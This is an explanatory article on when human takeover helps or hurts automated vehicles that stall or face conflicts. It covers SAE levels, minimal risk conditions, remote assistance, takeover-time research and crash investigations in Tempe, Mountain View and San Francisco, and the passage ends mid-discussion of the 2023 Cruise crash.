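# Human intervention in stalled self-driving cars: when taking over helps and when it makes things worse

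## What it means for a self-driving car to get stuck, and who can step in

A self-driving car that cannot handle a situation usually stops and sends a help request to a person elsewhere. Suppose a driverless taxi stops this way across a narrow street and blocks a fire engine. The firefighters can wait for the taxi company to deal with it, call the company, take another street, or get in and drive the taxi away themselves. These choices differ in who handles the problem, how much of the street that person can see, and how long they need.

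An automated driving system is the hardware and software that does all the driving, with no human driver, within the conditions its makers designed it for, such as certain roads, weather and speeds. These conditions are its operating domain, which the standards call the "operational design domain" (ODD). A domain can be very narrow. *J3016* (2021), the SAE International engineering standard that defines much of the field's vocabulary, gives the example of a system that works only in slow freeway traffic, in fair weather, with good lane markings and no construction.

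### Who has to act at each level

SAE International sorts driving automation into six levels, from 0 (none) to 5 (everywhere a human could drive). Levels 2, 3 and 4 matter most when a car gets stuck, because responsibility for acting shifts from level 2 to level 4 from the human to the machine.

At level 2 the car steers and controls its speed, but the human is still the driver, supervising the whole time and correcting the system whenever it goes wrong. If the car stops for no good reason, the driver takes over and continues.

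At level 3, an automated driving system does all the driving in the conditions it was designed for, and the person in the driver's seat need not watch the road as long as they can respond to an alert. When the system reaches a limit or detects a fault, it issues a "request to intervene" and keeps driving for at least several seconds. In that time, the person should take over steering, braking and accelerating. Takeover time is the time from the request, or from the moment the need arises, to the person's first control action. SAE also expects the person to notice an obvious fault, such as a blown tire, without an alert. If the person does nothing, the car may just stop in its lane.

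At level 4, the system must stop the car without relying on a human. Manufacturers do not have to let a human take over, and SAE notes that they may deliberately prevent it to reduce crash risk. SAE International (2021) lists local driverless taxis as an example of level 4 in its one-page chart of the levels, and says they may have no pedals or steering wheel. If a car has neither, a police officer cannot get in and drive it away.

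The September 2026 edition of SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* gives a short description of level 4: "human driving not needed to mitigate risk". SAE warns that its short descriptions are not the definitions. The words "to mitigate risk" cover the danger of a crash but leave open whether someone will have to come and help the car finish its trip or clear the street.

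Level 3 is becoming rare. According to S&P Global's *Why level 2+ is outpacing level 3 autonomous driving* (2026), BMW is dropping its level 3 system from this year's revised 7 Series, and Mercedes-Benz will probably do the same with the S-Class and EQS. Buyers paid €6,000 to €7,000 for a system that, until recently, worked only in good weather at up to 60 km/h on approved German motorways, and the manufacturer was liable whenever it was on. Most human intervention therefore involves either a driver correcting a moving level 2 car or the various people who might help a stopped level 4 taxi.

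### What "minimal risk" leaves out

When a level 4 system cannot or should not continue a trip, it performs a minimal risk maneuver, such as pulling over or braking to a stop in its lane. This brings the car to a minimal risk condition, which SAE International defines as a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash "when a given trip cannot or should not be continued".

That definition is about crashes, and it is relative. "Minimal" means the lowest risk among the options open to this car at this moment, which may still be high. The definition doesn't cover harm to people whom the car will never touch, such as the patient in an ambulance two cars back. Considering crash risk alone, Wolfgang Kröger of ETH Zurich and Leon Johann Brettin of TU Braunschweig write in *Automated vehicles* (2026) that the condition is the state with the least risk in the current situation and not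 necessarily a safe one. A car that stops in a motorway lane may have done the least dangerous thing available to it and still be in a dangerous place, and the danger can grow as traffic changes around it.

SAE's term "minimal risk condition" covers a wide range of outcomes, from stopping in the current lane to driving back to the depot. A 2022 commentary from the Stanford Center for Internet and Society describes three level 4 cars that all stop in a live traffic lane. One has a broken driveshaft in heavy traffic, and another has met a blizzard that makes a narrow road impassable for everyone. No driver, human or automated, could have done better in either case. The third has hit a deer and lost critical sensors. The car is still physically able to reach the shoulder, but its automated driving system cannot take it there because the software can no longer detect whether the way is clear.

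For the deer case, the commentary distinguishes between an attainable and an expected minimal risk condition, which the 2021 standard does not. The attainable one is the best stop the system can manage in its present state. The expected one is the stop a working system should manage, given the rest of the vehicle and the road. If any stop a system can manage counted as its minimal risk condition, a system that can only brake in its lane would always achieve it and so qualify as level 4. Yet a car that stops in its lane when the human fails to respond has long been the textbook example of level 3. The commentary therefore proposes that the system should at minimum stop outside the active lanes unless the road or the rest of the vehicle prevents it, and that anything less should count as a failure of the system, even if an understandable one. It concedes that it is hard to decide what belongs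 to the driving system and what belongs to the rest of the vehicle, such as whether a brake actuator is part of the system.

The argument is strong, but this minimum standard covers only lanes, so a car that has pulled over in front of a fire station still meets it.

In *When Stopping Fails*, Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues (2026), researchers at two University of California campuses, collected cases of this kind. They note that the usual reasoning, that less motion means less chance of a collision, assumes everyone else can adapt to a stationary car, which sometimes they cannot. During severe weather in Austin in 2024, several driverless cars pulled over as a precaution and partly blocked traffic, including a ramp. San Francisco's transportation agency reported cars that made unplanned stops in front of buses, light rail and streetcars. The cases come from news reports and public hearings,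 so they show that such stops happen but not how often.

A stall is a stop in or near traffic after which the car does not move on by itself in a reasonable time, whatever the cause. A car stuck halfway through a turn because its software has not settled on a path is stalled, whether or not the company would call its state a minimal risk condition, but a car that has reached a minimal risk condition in an empty parking lot is not.

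### Why cars stop

Kröger and Brettin list nearly 30 reasons why a privately owned car might perform a minimal risk maneuver and sort them into three groups. They drew the list from outside sources and their own experience, and do not claim it is complete.

The largest group of causes is failures within the operating domain, where something goes wrong in a place the car ought to be able to drive. Examples are a failed internal power supply, software errors, a lost radio connection, flash ice, and objects on the road. A smaller group involves the limits of the domain, as when a private car reaches the end of the stretch its system was designed for and the driver has not taken over. The remaining group is events that the designers did not consider or whose severity they underestimated, such as odd behavior by the occupants or a flood deeper than any they had planned for.

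The boundaries between these groups are not sharp. Poor lane markings fall under failure within the domain, for example, while incorrect markings fall under its limits. A stop's group also doesn't determine who can help. In the first group, if the power supply has died, remote workers can do little and someone has to come and fetch the car. If the car has stopped for an object on the road, a single answer from a remote worker may be enough. In one of SAE's examples, a car stops for an object that appears too large to drive over. A remote worker looks through the car's cameras, sees that the object is an empty bag, and tells the system to proceed.

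### The people who can intervene

That worker is giving remote assistance, in which a distant person supplies information, an approval or a suggested path while the car keeps doing the driving. In remote driving, a distant person steers, brakes and accelerates the car over a network link. Latency matters much more in remote driving. It is the delay between something happening at the car and the remote person seeing it, or between that person's input and the car's response.

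Remote assistance and remote driving are easy to confuse, and the operator's equipment doesn't show which one is happening. *Towards a Joint Understanding of Remote Operation for Vehicles* (Shi, Wolf and colleagues, 2026), by a German group led by the federal road research institute, proposes a clearer test. It divides the car's software into parts that sense, plan and act, and classifies the human's role by where their input enters. If the input enters at sensing or planning, the person is assisting. If it goes straight to the controllers or actuators, the person is driving. For example, a worker who turns a steering wheel to show that the car should go round a shadow on the road is only assisting, as long as the software treats this as a hint about the shadow. The paper also describes a few remote actions that fit neither category well, such as ordering a safe stop, releasing a car to continue,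 switching the system off or sounding the horn.

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, says its remote assistants do not directly control its cars. Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* reports about 70 of them on duty at any time for more than 3,000 vehicles, roughly one for every 43. The assistants answer requests from the driving system, as there are too few of them to watch each car.

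Waymo has other staff for anything involving police, firefighters or ambulance crews (first responders). In a plan filed with the state of Texas, the company describes a remote event response team that talks to responders at the scene, confirms that the car will stay put, and explains how to disengage the system, cut the power or drive the car manually. A separate roadside crew travels to the scene and can move the car. Responders reach the company through a toll-free hotline or a QR code on the front side windows, according to Smart Cities Dive. They may also end up driving the car themselves, as a police officer did in Austin in March 2026 when a Waymo car blocked an ambulance.

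What people inside the car can do depends on the car. In a level 4 vehicle with ordinary controls, the system may prompt a person in the driver's seat to resume driving, and if nobody responds, it stops the car itself. SAE International counts passengers in a driverless taxi as neither drivers nor fallback. At most, they have a button to request a stop or contact staff.

| Who | Where they are | What they control | What they can see |
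|---|---|---|---|
| Remote assistant | An operations center, possibly on another continent | Nothing directly; sends information, approvals or a suggested path | What the car's own sensors transmit |
| Remote driver | A workstation with a network link to the car | Steering, brakes and accelerator, with some latency | The car's camera images, slightly late |
| Company roadside crew | On the road until they reach the car | Manual controls, or a tow | The whole scene, once there |
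| Licensed person on board | In the driver's seat, or able to get into it | Steering wheel and pedals, if the car has them and the system permits a takeover | The road through the windows |
| Passenger with a button | A passenger seat | A request to stop or to speak to staff | The street, but often not the reason for the stop |
| First responder | At the scene or nearby | Manual controls, after getting in and disengaging the system | The whole scene, including the emergency |

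People in both remote roles depend on the stranded car for their view of the street. Kröger and Brettin point out that the car's own system, including its sensors, remains the remote person's main source of data after the stop. A fault that blinds the car can therefore blind the remote helper too. Someone at the scene can see the street directly but has to get there first.

### Better judgment, later

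The case for human intervention is that people can cope with situations nobody planned for. Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon who works on the safety of such systems, told Axios that people can "muddle through a novel situation with high uncertainty", which is where he thinks machine learning is at its worst. Kröger and Brettin are less sure that this applies to a person in a control room. They find it paradoxical that engineers built automation to remove human error and then hand its hardest moments back to a human. That person may go from idleness to an urgent decision within moments, with incomplete information and perhaps several other cars to look after. Kröger and Brettin think mistakes are rather likely at first and expect fewer with experience. They reasoned about the job rather than measuring how people do it, and Koopman's remark is also an expert's opinion.

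Even a human with better judgment than the software takes longer to step in, and how much the delay matters depends on where the car is and what it is doing. In a moving car, a person has only a few seconds to take over, and a late or clumsy takeover can cause a crash that the software might have avoided. A car stopped on a wide shoulder with its flashers on can sit for ten minutes with little harm to anyone, so there is no reason to rush a person into moving it. If the car is blocking a fire engine, the same delay affects people who have nothing to do with the car. A firefighter who can move it in one minute, even clumsily, may then be more useful than a specialist who needs ten.

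## Taking over a moving car

A person in the driver's seat can reach a moving car's controls sooner than any remote worker. In a sudden conflict, that person is still usually too late, mainly because the car travels so far while they react.

### The distance covered before braking begins

A car's stopping distance is the distance it covers while the driver, human or automated, reacts, plus the distance it covers while braking:

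$$d = v\,t + \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

Here *v* is the speed in meters per second, *t* the reaction time in seconds and *a* the braking rate in meters per second squared. At 50 km/h, or 13.9 meters per second, a car travels about 3 meters before braking begins if an automated system responds in 0.2 seconds, and about 21 meters if a human responds in 1.5 seconds. Firm braking at 7 m/s² adds about 14 meters in either case, so the automated car stops after roughly 17 meters and the human-driven car after roughly 35. If a pedestrian steps out 20 meters ahead, the automated car stops in time, but the human-driven car hits the pedestrian at the full 50 km/h because the driver has not yet started braking. If the pedestrian is 25 meters ahead, the human-driven car still hits them at about 42 km/h.

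Better brakes shorten only the braking distance. The gap between the two cars comes from the distance travelled before braking, so it grows with speed, from 18 meters at 50 km/h to 43 meters at 120 km/h.

Both reaction times are optimistic assumptions. The 0.2 seconds excludes the time the software takes to recognize a hazard, which can be far longer. The 1.5 seconds suits a person who is already driving. Someone supervising an automated car also has to judge whether the software is about to respond, and the car keeps moving while they wait to find out. Network latency would add to the delay for a remote driver.

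### How much warning a driver needs

Makers of level 3 cars try to give drivers enough time to take over by warning them early. In *“Take over!” How long does it take to get the driver back into the loop?*, Gold, Damböck and colleagues (2013) report an early experiment on how much warning drivers need. They put 32 BMW employees in a simulated self-driving car, traveling at 120 km/h on a three-lane freeway. They told the participants that the system was flawless and needed no watching, and gave them an absorbing visual task on a screen. After about a quarter of an hour, the car in front swerved aside to reveal a crash blocking the lane. At the same moment, a tone and a dashboard icon signaled the participant to take over. Half of the participants had 5 seconds before they would hit the wreck, and half had 7.

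With 5 seconds of warning, drivers first braked after 2.06 seconds on average and first steered after 2.27. With 7 seconds, they braked after 3.10 seconds and steered after 3.65, so they used about half of the extra time to decide and left the other half for the maneuver. A comparison group drove the same road by hand with no warning tone. In the 5-second version, this group reacted after 1.23 seconds on average, but that figure comes from only four people because the researchers excluded a fifth who had changed lanes before the crash came into view.

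The participants who took over from the automation also drove worse than those who had been driving all along. They braked or swerved two to three times as hard, with peak accelerations averaging 6.8 m/s² after 5 seconds of warning and 5.7 after 7, against 2.9 and 1.8 for the manual drivers. Three people in the 5-second group made needless full stops or swerved onto the hard shoulder. Few of those who changed lanes looked over their shoulder first. The middle lane happened to be empty, but Gold and colleagues note that a vehicle in the blind spot could have led to a collision in either group. The sample was small, young and drawn from one carmaker's staff, so the exact times matter less than the pattern. Drivers with less warning act sooner but badly, and even those with 7 seconds drove worse than the manual drivers.

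Other experiments give very different times. The review *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (2025) found study averages from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with an overall mean of 2.72 seconds. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) pooled 520 average takeover times from 129 studies to explain these differences. It used a statistical model to estimate how the average changes when one condition changes and everything else stays the same. The baseline is a level 3 car in an urgent situation with no other traffic to consider. The car gives an audible alert to a driver who is looking at a screen but not holding it.

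| Condition | Estimated mean takeover time |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 2.15 s |
| Level 2 instead of level 3 | 1.62 s |
| Alert also vibrates | 1.80 s |
| Driver is not doing a visual task | 1.95 s |
| Driver must take other traffic into account | 2.58 s |
| Alert has no sound | 2.66 s |
| Driver is holding a device | 2.71 s |
| Situation is not urgent | 3.43 s |

Urgency makes the largest difference in the table. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that people often could respond faster but see no need to, so a long takeover time may only mean that the driver used the available time to check the mirrors and adjust the seat. Practice also helps. In studies where people took over twice, they were about one second faster the next time. The averages are probably optimistic because most of the 129 studies tested each person under several conditions, while a driver on a real road may well be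 facing an emergency takeover for the first time.

Averages are also the wrong statistic for safety, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge. Crashes come from the slowest responses, such as that of a driver who has fallen asleep. They say their analysis cannot support any general rule on how many seconds of warning are enough.

Slow responses are easier to see when the takeover is not urgent. Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Take-over time in highly automated vehicles*, asked 26 drivers either to read a newspaper or to monitor the system, and occasionally prompted them to take back control with no danger ahead. Drivers were slower, and their times varied more, when they were reading. The takeover times ranged from 1.9 to 25.7 seconds, according to *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (2026). A car at 120 km/h covers more than 850 meters in 25.7 seconds.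 In the University of Southampton's *‘Takeover time’ in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017), Stanton advised designers to allow for the full range of response times rather than the mean or median.

### Touching the wheel and having control

All these figures measure the time to the first deliberate input. Before that input, the driver has to notice the alert, look at the road, work out what is happening, choose a response and get hands and feet into position. Under time pressure, people can react quickly by spending less time working out what is happening. Zhang and colleagues therefore warn that a short takeover time can be a sign of danger, because people respond fastest when they need to swerve or brake hard.

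Drivers take even longer to regain steady control. *Transition to manual* (Merat, Jamson and colleagues, 2014) used a simulator to compare switching the automation off at fixed intervals with switching it off based on how long the driver had been looking away from the road. The main result, according to Venturer's *Literature Review of Handover Issues*, written for a British driverless-car project, was that drivers at 70 mph took 35 to 40 seconds to steady the car's position in its lane, during which the car travels more than a kilometer. The same review describes an earlier simulator study by Merat and Jamson, in which drivers responded to the handover signal at once but braked less effectively than people who had been driving by hand, because they knew less about what was around them.

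A wobble within the lane is harmless on an empty motorway, but it matters a great deal if the driver takes over because a car is drifting in from the left, and the driver's first move is to steer right.

### Tempe, March 2018

On the evening of March 18, 2018, a Volvo SUV fitted with Uber's experimental automated driving system struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An operator sat behind the wheel to watch the road and take over in an emergency. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the last seconds before the crash.

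The car's radar first detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was doing 44 mph (71 km/h). The software never classified her as a pedestrian. It switched between vehicle, bicycle and unknown object, and each time it discarded the record of where she had been, so it kept treating her as stationary or as moving along the next lane. It did not place her squarely in the car's path until 1.2 seconds before impact.

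For the next second, the car held back its brakes. Uber had designed this pause, called action suppression, for any situation that needed very hard or abrupt braking, because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently for no reason. During the pause, the software was meant to check that the hazard was real, and the operator could take over. But the system did not alert the operator when the pause began. The pause ended 0.2 seconds before impact, and the software calculated that it could not avoid the collision within its braking limit of 0.71 g. Uber had not designed it to brake hard just to make a crash less severe, so it sounded an alert and planned a gentle slowdown. The operator turned the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit the woman at 39 mph (63 km/h), and braked 0.7 seconds after impact.

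Based on the speeds in the NTSB's timeline, the car was about 22 meters from the woman when the pause began. By the braking part of the stopping-distance formula, stopping within that distance would have taken about 0.85 g, more than the software's limit but less than the 0.92 g that Tempe police found the car could average on that road. Brakes take a moment to reach full force, so an immediate emergency stop might still have ended in a collision, but at a much lower speed.

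The operator was streaming a video on her phone and looked down for five of the last six seconds. The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had 2 to 4 seconds to see the woman and begin to respond. The formula gives a similar answer. The car came out of a curve 74 meters from the point of impact and needed about 21 meters to brake, which left 53 meters, or 2.7 seconds. That is enough for someone already watching the road but marginal for someone looking up from a screen, since Gold's participants needed 2 to 3 seconds even with an alarm.

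The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause and Uber's poor oversight of its operators as a contributing cause. It also cited automation complacency, the tendency to monitor a machine less carefully the more reliable it seems. Uber's test cars had driven that route about 50,000 times. The company's emergency plan depended on the operator's attention, which tends to decline over many uneventful trips.

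The car also had Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking, which could detect pedestrians. Uber disabled it whenever its own system was driving, because the two sets of radar could interfere and the brakes had no way of ranking competing commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's path. With no response from the driver, its system avoided the collision in 17 of them and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, but the British group Thatcham Research got a broadly similar result on a test track with a real car and a motorized dummy pushing a bicycle. After the crash, Uber left Volvo's system switched on and gradually removed the pause.

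### Mountain View, October 2018

Seven months later, a Waymo test driver in Mountain View, California, was paying attention and reacted fast, but the takeover still led to an injury serious enough to need an ambulance. According to Waymo's collision report (2018), the car was driving itself at about 21 mph in the second lane of El Camino Real when a car in the lane to its left began to move over to get around a truck. The test driver took manual control and started to change into the lane on the right. A motorcyclist doing about 28 mph had just entered that lane to overtake, and the Waymo car's right rear corner struck the motorcycle. According to the report, the driver changed lanes "out of an abundance of caution".

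Gold and colleagues had worried about this kind of accident five years earlier, in which a driver under pressure swerves into a lane without knowing what is in it. In Waymo's *The very human challenge of safe driving* (2018), the chief executive wrote that the driver had not seen the motorcyclist, while the car's system had been tracking both the rider and the merging car. He wrote that, according to the company's simulation, the system would have avoided a collision by slowing down and shifting slightly within its own lane.

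The case also shows how a human takeover can make things worse. If the driver had done nothing, the software would still have been driving. By taking over, he replaced a system that could see in every direction with a person who was looking at one car.

### Replaying a takeover in simulation

Waymo's claim rests on counterfactual simulation, which replays the moments after a takeover to find out what the car would have done without it. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall, Daniel and colleagues, 2020), written entirely by Waymo employees, explains how the company does this.

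They begin with the car's recorded position, speed and acceleration just before the person took over. They feed these and the recorded sensor data to the version of the driving software the car was running, and let it drive a simulated car for a few seconds. Then they compare the simulated car's path with the recorded paths of everyone else. If the paths never overlap, there is no collision.

If they do overlap, the replay needs another step, because the other people in the recording were reacting to the human operator. Schwall and colleagues give the example of a car that slows for a pedestrian who has no intention of crossing. The operator sees this, takes over and keeps going, so the driver behind never brakes. In the replay, the automated car slows down and the recorded car behind drives straight through it, though a real driver would have braked. Waymo therefore replaces the recorded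 path with a model of how a person would respond, with a reaction time and limits on braking and swerving. If the cars still collide, analysts estimate how severe the impact would have been.

The paper covers 6.1 million miles that Waymo's cars drove in the Phoenix area in 2019 with trained operators on board, plus 65,000 miles with nobody at the wheel. The cars had 20 real contacts with other road users or objects, many of them trivial. In another 27 cases, about one for every 225,000 miles driven with an operator, the operator took over and avoided a contact that, according to the replay, would otherwise have happened. Two of the real contacts also came after a takeover, and the replay showed that they would have been moderately worse without it.

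Some of the prevented contacts would have been serious. Late one night, a car came toward the Waymo vehicle on the wrong side of the road. In the replay, the software stopped in its lane and the oncoming car hit it at 29 mph. In another case, a tractor-trailer ran a stop sign, and the simulated car had only slowed from 44 to 31 mph when they collided. In four cases, the Waymo car was slowing for a right turn when someone tried to pass it on the right, and the software would have turned into them. An attentive person could see what the other driver was trying to do and wait. None of the simulated crashes was likely to cause severe or life-threatening injury, but five would probably have set off an airbag.

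These cases are consistent with the arithmetic on reaction times. Waymo's operators were already watching the road, and people who are watching can act on an early sign of trouble, before the conflict becomes urgent.

Takeovers that matter are nonetheless rare. Schwall and colleagues found no simulated contact after more than 99.9 percent of disengagements, so the 29 simulated contacts imply at least 29,000 disengagements. Most disengagements had nothing to do with safety, so those without a simulated contact were not all mistakes. The paper counts 27 crashes that takeovers prevented or softened, but it does not count crashes that takeovers caused, as in Mountain View. We therefore cannot use it to work out how often takeovers made things worse or what their net benefit was.

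### What a company's own simulation can prove

A replay is most reliable for showing what the software would have done, because it runs the same program on the same sensor data over a few seconds. Waymo can therefore say with some confidence that its car in Mountain View would have slowed and stayed in its lane. The motorcyclist was passing in the next lane, so the car would very likely have missed the motorcycle.

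The claim that there would have been no collision at all is weaker, because it also depends on how the merging driver would have responded to a slowing car, which nobody observed. Schwall and colleagues acknowledge that their method has this limitation in general. Some of their simulated contacts might never have happened, because the other driver would have reacted differently, and some takeovers that looked unnecessary might have prevented a crash with someone who was distracted. Their model produces only one response for each situation, although real people would respond in a range of ways.

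Outsiders also have to trust much of what Waymo reports. Its models of human behavior are proprietary, and its account of Mountain View included neither the replay nor its assumptions about the merging car. The company also had an obvious interest in the result. Its 2020 paper is much better evidence than the 2018 post because it covers every contact over a fixed period, including 29 simulated ones that count against the software, and describes the method in enough detail to criticize. But nobody outside the company can rerun the cases. Volvo's Tempe simulation had the same weakness until Thatcham's physical test supported its result.

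Simulation results also depend on which cases are chosen. Waymo's *Replaying real life* (2021) reports simulations of the company's software in every fatal crash in Chandler, Arizona, from 2008 to 2017, except those outside the software's operating domain. That exclusion is reasonable, but it limits the result to conditions the cars already handle. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) states that neither simulation nor actual driving alone provides enough information to decide confidently that a system is ready.

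Schwall and colleagues caution that Waymo chooses the operators in their data for their good driving records, trains them in defensive driving, restricts their phone use and monitors them for drowsiness. These operators have nothing to do but watch. Uber also had a camera on its operator in Tempe, but the NTSB found that the company did not properly use its tools for monitoring staff. The owner of a level 2 car does much the same job as these operators without being selected or trained for it.

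## What a stopped car should do: wait, move or ask

Once a car has stopped, tenths of a second matter less, so there is time to choose what to do next. The car can wait for a crew, drive on by itself, perhaps only to the next gap at the curb, or send a question to a remote worker and stay stopped until it gets an answer. The best choice depends mostly on what the car is blocking, how far its software can still be trusted, and how soon someone answers.

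### How long an answer is worth waiting for

While the car stands still, it holds people up, and another vehicle may hit it. Let *r* be the cost of one minute of standing still. If the car moves at once under its own software, it may hit something that its sensors missed. Let *A* be the expected harm of that move, meaning the harm of each possible outcome multiplied by its probability, all added up. If a person looks at the scene first, the expected harm of moving afterwards is *H*. It should be smaller than *A*, because the person can catch some of the software's mistakes. If the answer takes *w* minutes, asking costs *rw* + *H* and moving at once costs *A*. Asking is therefore better when

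$$w < \frac{A - H}{r}$$

This rule is an illustration with made-up units and does not come from a standard or a study. Suppose *A* is 6 and *H* is 2. On a quiet street where the penalty for standing still is 0.5 per minute, asking is better if the answer comes within 8 minutes. For the same car, software and remote worker in front of a fire station, where the penalty is 8 per minute, the limit is half a minute.

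If the remote worker sees only the same poor camera picture that confused the software, *H* may be no lower than *A*, and then asking is not worth any wait. Minutes already spent waiting do not count, so after 7 minutes on the quiet street, the car should still compare 8 minutes with the wait that remains. A long silence matters only if it suggests that no answer is coming, for instance because the link is down.

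The waiting time is the easiest quantity to estimate, since a company can record how long its staff take to answer and how many requests are in the queue. It can also learn something about *H* by checking old answers against what happened next. *A* is much harder to estimate, because the software's estimate of the danger comes from the same sensors and programs whose failure may have stopped the car, and it omits any object the software has not detected. Much of *r* depends on people the car cannot detect, such as a patient in an ambulance four streets away. A map of fire stations and a microphone for sirens would help, but *r* can jump from 0.5 to 8 while the car is waiting, and the harm to a delayed patient may not grow evenly with each minute.

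The rule also adds up delay and injury as if they were the same kind of thing. Someone who thinks a company has a stronger duty not to run people over than not to delay them would give *A* more weight and accept longer waits.

### Leaving a minimal risk condition

Most research on minimal risk maneuvers only covers events up to the point when the car stops. Kröger and Brettin look at what happens next, mainly for privately owned cars with a remote operator on call. The operator first has to find out which car has stopped and why, then run what they call a health check to see whether the cause is gone. If it is, the car can go back into traffic. If it isn't, someone has to take the car away, for example to a repair shop. An intermediate option is what they call limping, where the car drives a short way with reduced abilities to a better place.

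Their advice depends on where the car has stopped. In a motorway lane, the traffic is so much faster than the stopped car that the operator should try hard to move it, at least to the shoulder. Moving it is also dangerous, because the connection could drop halfway, a faulty car could swerve into the faster lane and stop there, and drivers who have got used to a stationary car may not expect it to start rolling. On a motorway shoulder, it may be better to leave the car where it is, even if it could drive, because it would have to merge into fast traffic from a standstill.

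Kröger and Brettin consider a stop in town less critical, because traffic is slower and drivers are more used to stopped cars. An operator should still get the car out of the lane if that is safe. If the car is already at the side of the road, there is time to arrange a pickup.

This ranking makes sense for crash risk but can be backwards for obstruction. Traffic at 25 mph is unlikely to hit a car stopped across a fire station's exit hard enough to kill anyone, but few places are worse for a car to stop, because it can block fire engines. An operations center that ranked requests by crash risk alone would help that car after one on a motorway shoulder.

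To see how such decisions unfold, Kröger and Brettin drew "scenario trees" for five of their nearly 30 causes of a stop. They started each tree with one cause, such as a failed power supply, and asked yes-or-no questions about the state of the car and what the car or the operator could do, until each branch reached an end state. In most cases, the car could carry out its maneuver and stop safely. In some, it would have kept driving while breaking traffic rules or exceeding its own design limits, which raises the question of whether someone should monitor the cars continuously from outside. Many branches ended with the car temporarily back on the road, sometimes with part of its system still defective.

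The trees came from two brainstorming sessions with at most eight people. Their branches have no probabilities, so the trees can show that a bad outcome is possible but not how often it would happen. Kröger and Brettin also made many assumptions to keep the number of branches manageable, and they say these assumptions need checking.

The trees show how much the operator has to do. They must go suddenly from idleness to an urgent decision, understand the scene inside and outside the car, make sure the cause of the stop is gone, and perhaps take responsibility for a partly broken car driving a short distance. They may also have to work out how the car should rejoin traffic, propose another maneuver if its own plan is no good, and watch it until they can hand control back. Kröger and Brettin expect errors, because some of this may be new to the operator, who may also be at the end of a night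 shift. So *H* in the waiting rule can be large, especially in a service's early days, and a company cannot assume an answer is good because a human gave it.

Sometimes neither staying nor moving is acceptable. Kröger and Brettin note that such cases could raise legal problems for the operator who has to choose, but they do not say what the operator should do.

### Rules on moving again

European rules cover how a car should stop in more detail than how it may start again. Kröger and Brettin quote the EU's implementing regulation, which lets a fully automated vehicle leave a minimal risk condition (MRC) only after confirmation "that the cause of the MRC is no longer present". The confirmation can come from the car's self-checks, an on-board operator or a remote one, so the regulation does not require a human to give it. The procedure is left to the manufacturer's operating manual.

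Under German and Swiss rules, the operator checks the maneuvers the car proposes for returning to traffic and accepts one. In Germany, if the stationary car requests an alternative, the operator must suggest one and carry it out if the system accepts it, switching the automation off if necessary. In Switzerland, if the system cannot get the car out of the situation, only a driver at the scene may move it. Kröger and Brettin found no rules for what to do when the cause of the stop cannot be removed, or when the car has a partial fault such as the loss of its backup power.

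The international standard ISO 23793-1, published in 2024, goes further than the EU regulation. According to Kröger and Brettin, it always requires a human to interact with the system for a vehicle to resume after a minimal risk condition.

The waiting rule gives a rough idea of when that requirement helps. If a human takes 3 minutes to answer, asking on the quiet street causes 3.5 units of harm and moving at once causes 6, so the requirement saves 2.5. In front of the fire station, asking causes 26 units and moving at once causes 6, so the requirement adds 20. A requirement that applies everywhere protects against software that is wrong about the danger of moving, but it makes the people behind the car wait, so it works well only where somebody answers quickly.

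The EU's condition has a different weakness, because it depends on the cause of the stop. If a car stops because firefighters have laid a hose across the street, the regulation, read literally, keeps it there until the fire is out and the hose is removed, unless a person drives it away. The German duty to suggest another maneuver suits this case better, since an operator can propose backing up ten meters while the hose is still there.

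Both the EU and the ISO rules apply only once the car has reached a minimal risk condition. They do not cover a car that has braked to a halt but is still on its way to that condition, or one that is stuck halfway through a turn and never began a minimal risk maneuver. In San Francisco in 2023, a car did its worst damage during such an uncovered period, between its first stop and its intended stopping place.

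### San Francisco, October 2023

At 9:29 p.m. on October 2, 2023, an empty robotaxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, was crossing the intersection of 5th and Market Streets. A woman had entered the far crosswalk against the signal, walked through the robotaxi's lane and paused in the next one, where oncoming traffic blocked her way. A human-driven Nissan hit her at 21.7 mph (35 km/h) without braking, and the impact threw her into the robotaxi's path. The robotaxi hit her at 18.6 mph (30 km/h), 2.9 seconds after the Nissan did. The Nissan's driver fled.

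Cruise (2024) later published two investigations it had commissioned. The law firm Quinn Emanuel examined what the company knew and what it told regulators, and the engineering firm Exponent examined the technical causes. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) draws on both to build a single timeline, which shows how little time passed between the car's stop and its next movement.

| Seconds after the robotaxi hit her | What happened |
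|---|---|
| 0.23 | The left front wheel ran over her |
| 1.78 | The car came to a stop with her underneath |
| 1.83 | The car began to pull over, dragging her |
| 3.8 | A front wheel spun because her body was resisting the car's motion |
| Within 5 | Remote assistance staff in Arizona connected to the car, which was already pulling over |
| 5.8 | The software registered a mismatch between the wheels and began to stop the car |
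| 8.8 | The car came to rest about 20 feet (6 meters) further on |

The car reached 7.7 mph (12 km/h) during those 20 feet. According to Quinn Emanuel, Cruise's cars could look for a place to pull over for up to 100 feet, so this one might have dragged her much further if the mismatch between the wheels hadn't stopped it. The software never detected that there was a person under the car, although her legs were visible to a side camera the whole time.

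Exponent traced the second movement to two errors. The first was that the software misidentified where the car had been hit. It located impacts using its record of nearby objects from just before the collision. The woman was lying so close to the front of the car that its body hid most of her from the lidar, the laser sensors that measure distance. The lidar detected only a raised leg pointing toward the next lane, so the software classified the collision as a side impact. The programmed response to a side impact was to go to the outermost lane and stop there, whereas a frontal impact would have triggered an emergency stop.

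The car was already in the outermost lane, but Cruise's map mislabeled the lane's edge, so the software treated the position as unacceptable and drove on to find a better one. According to Exponent, the car would probably have stayed still if either the software had located the impact correctly or the map had been right.

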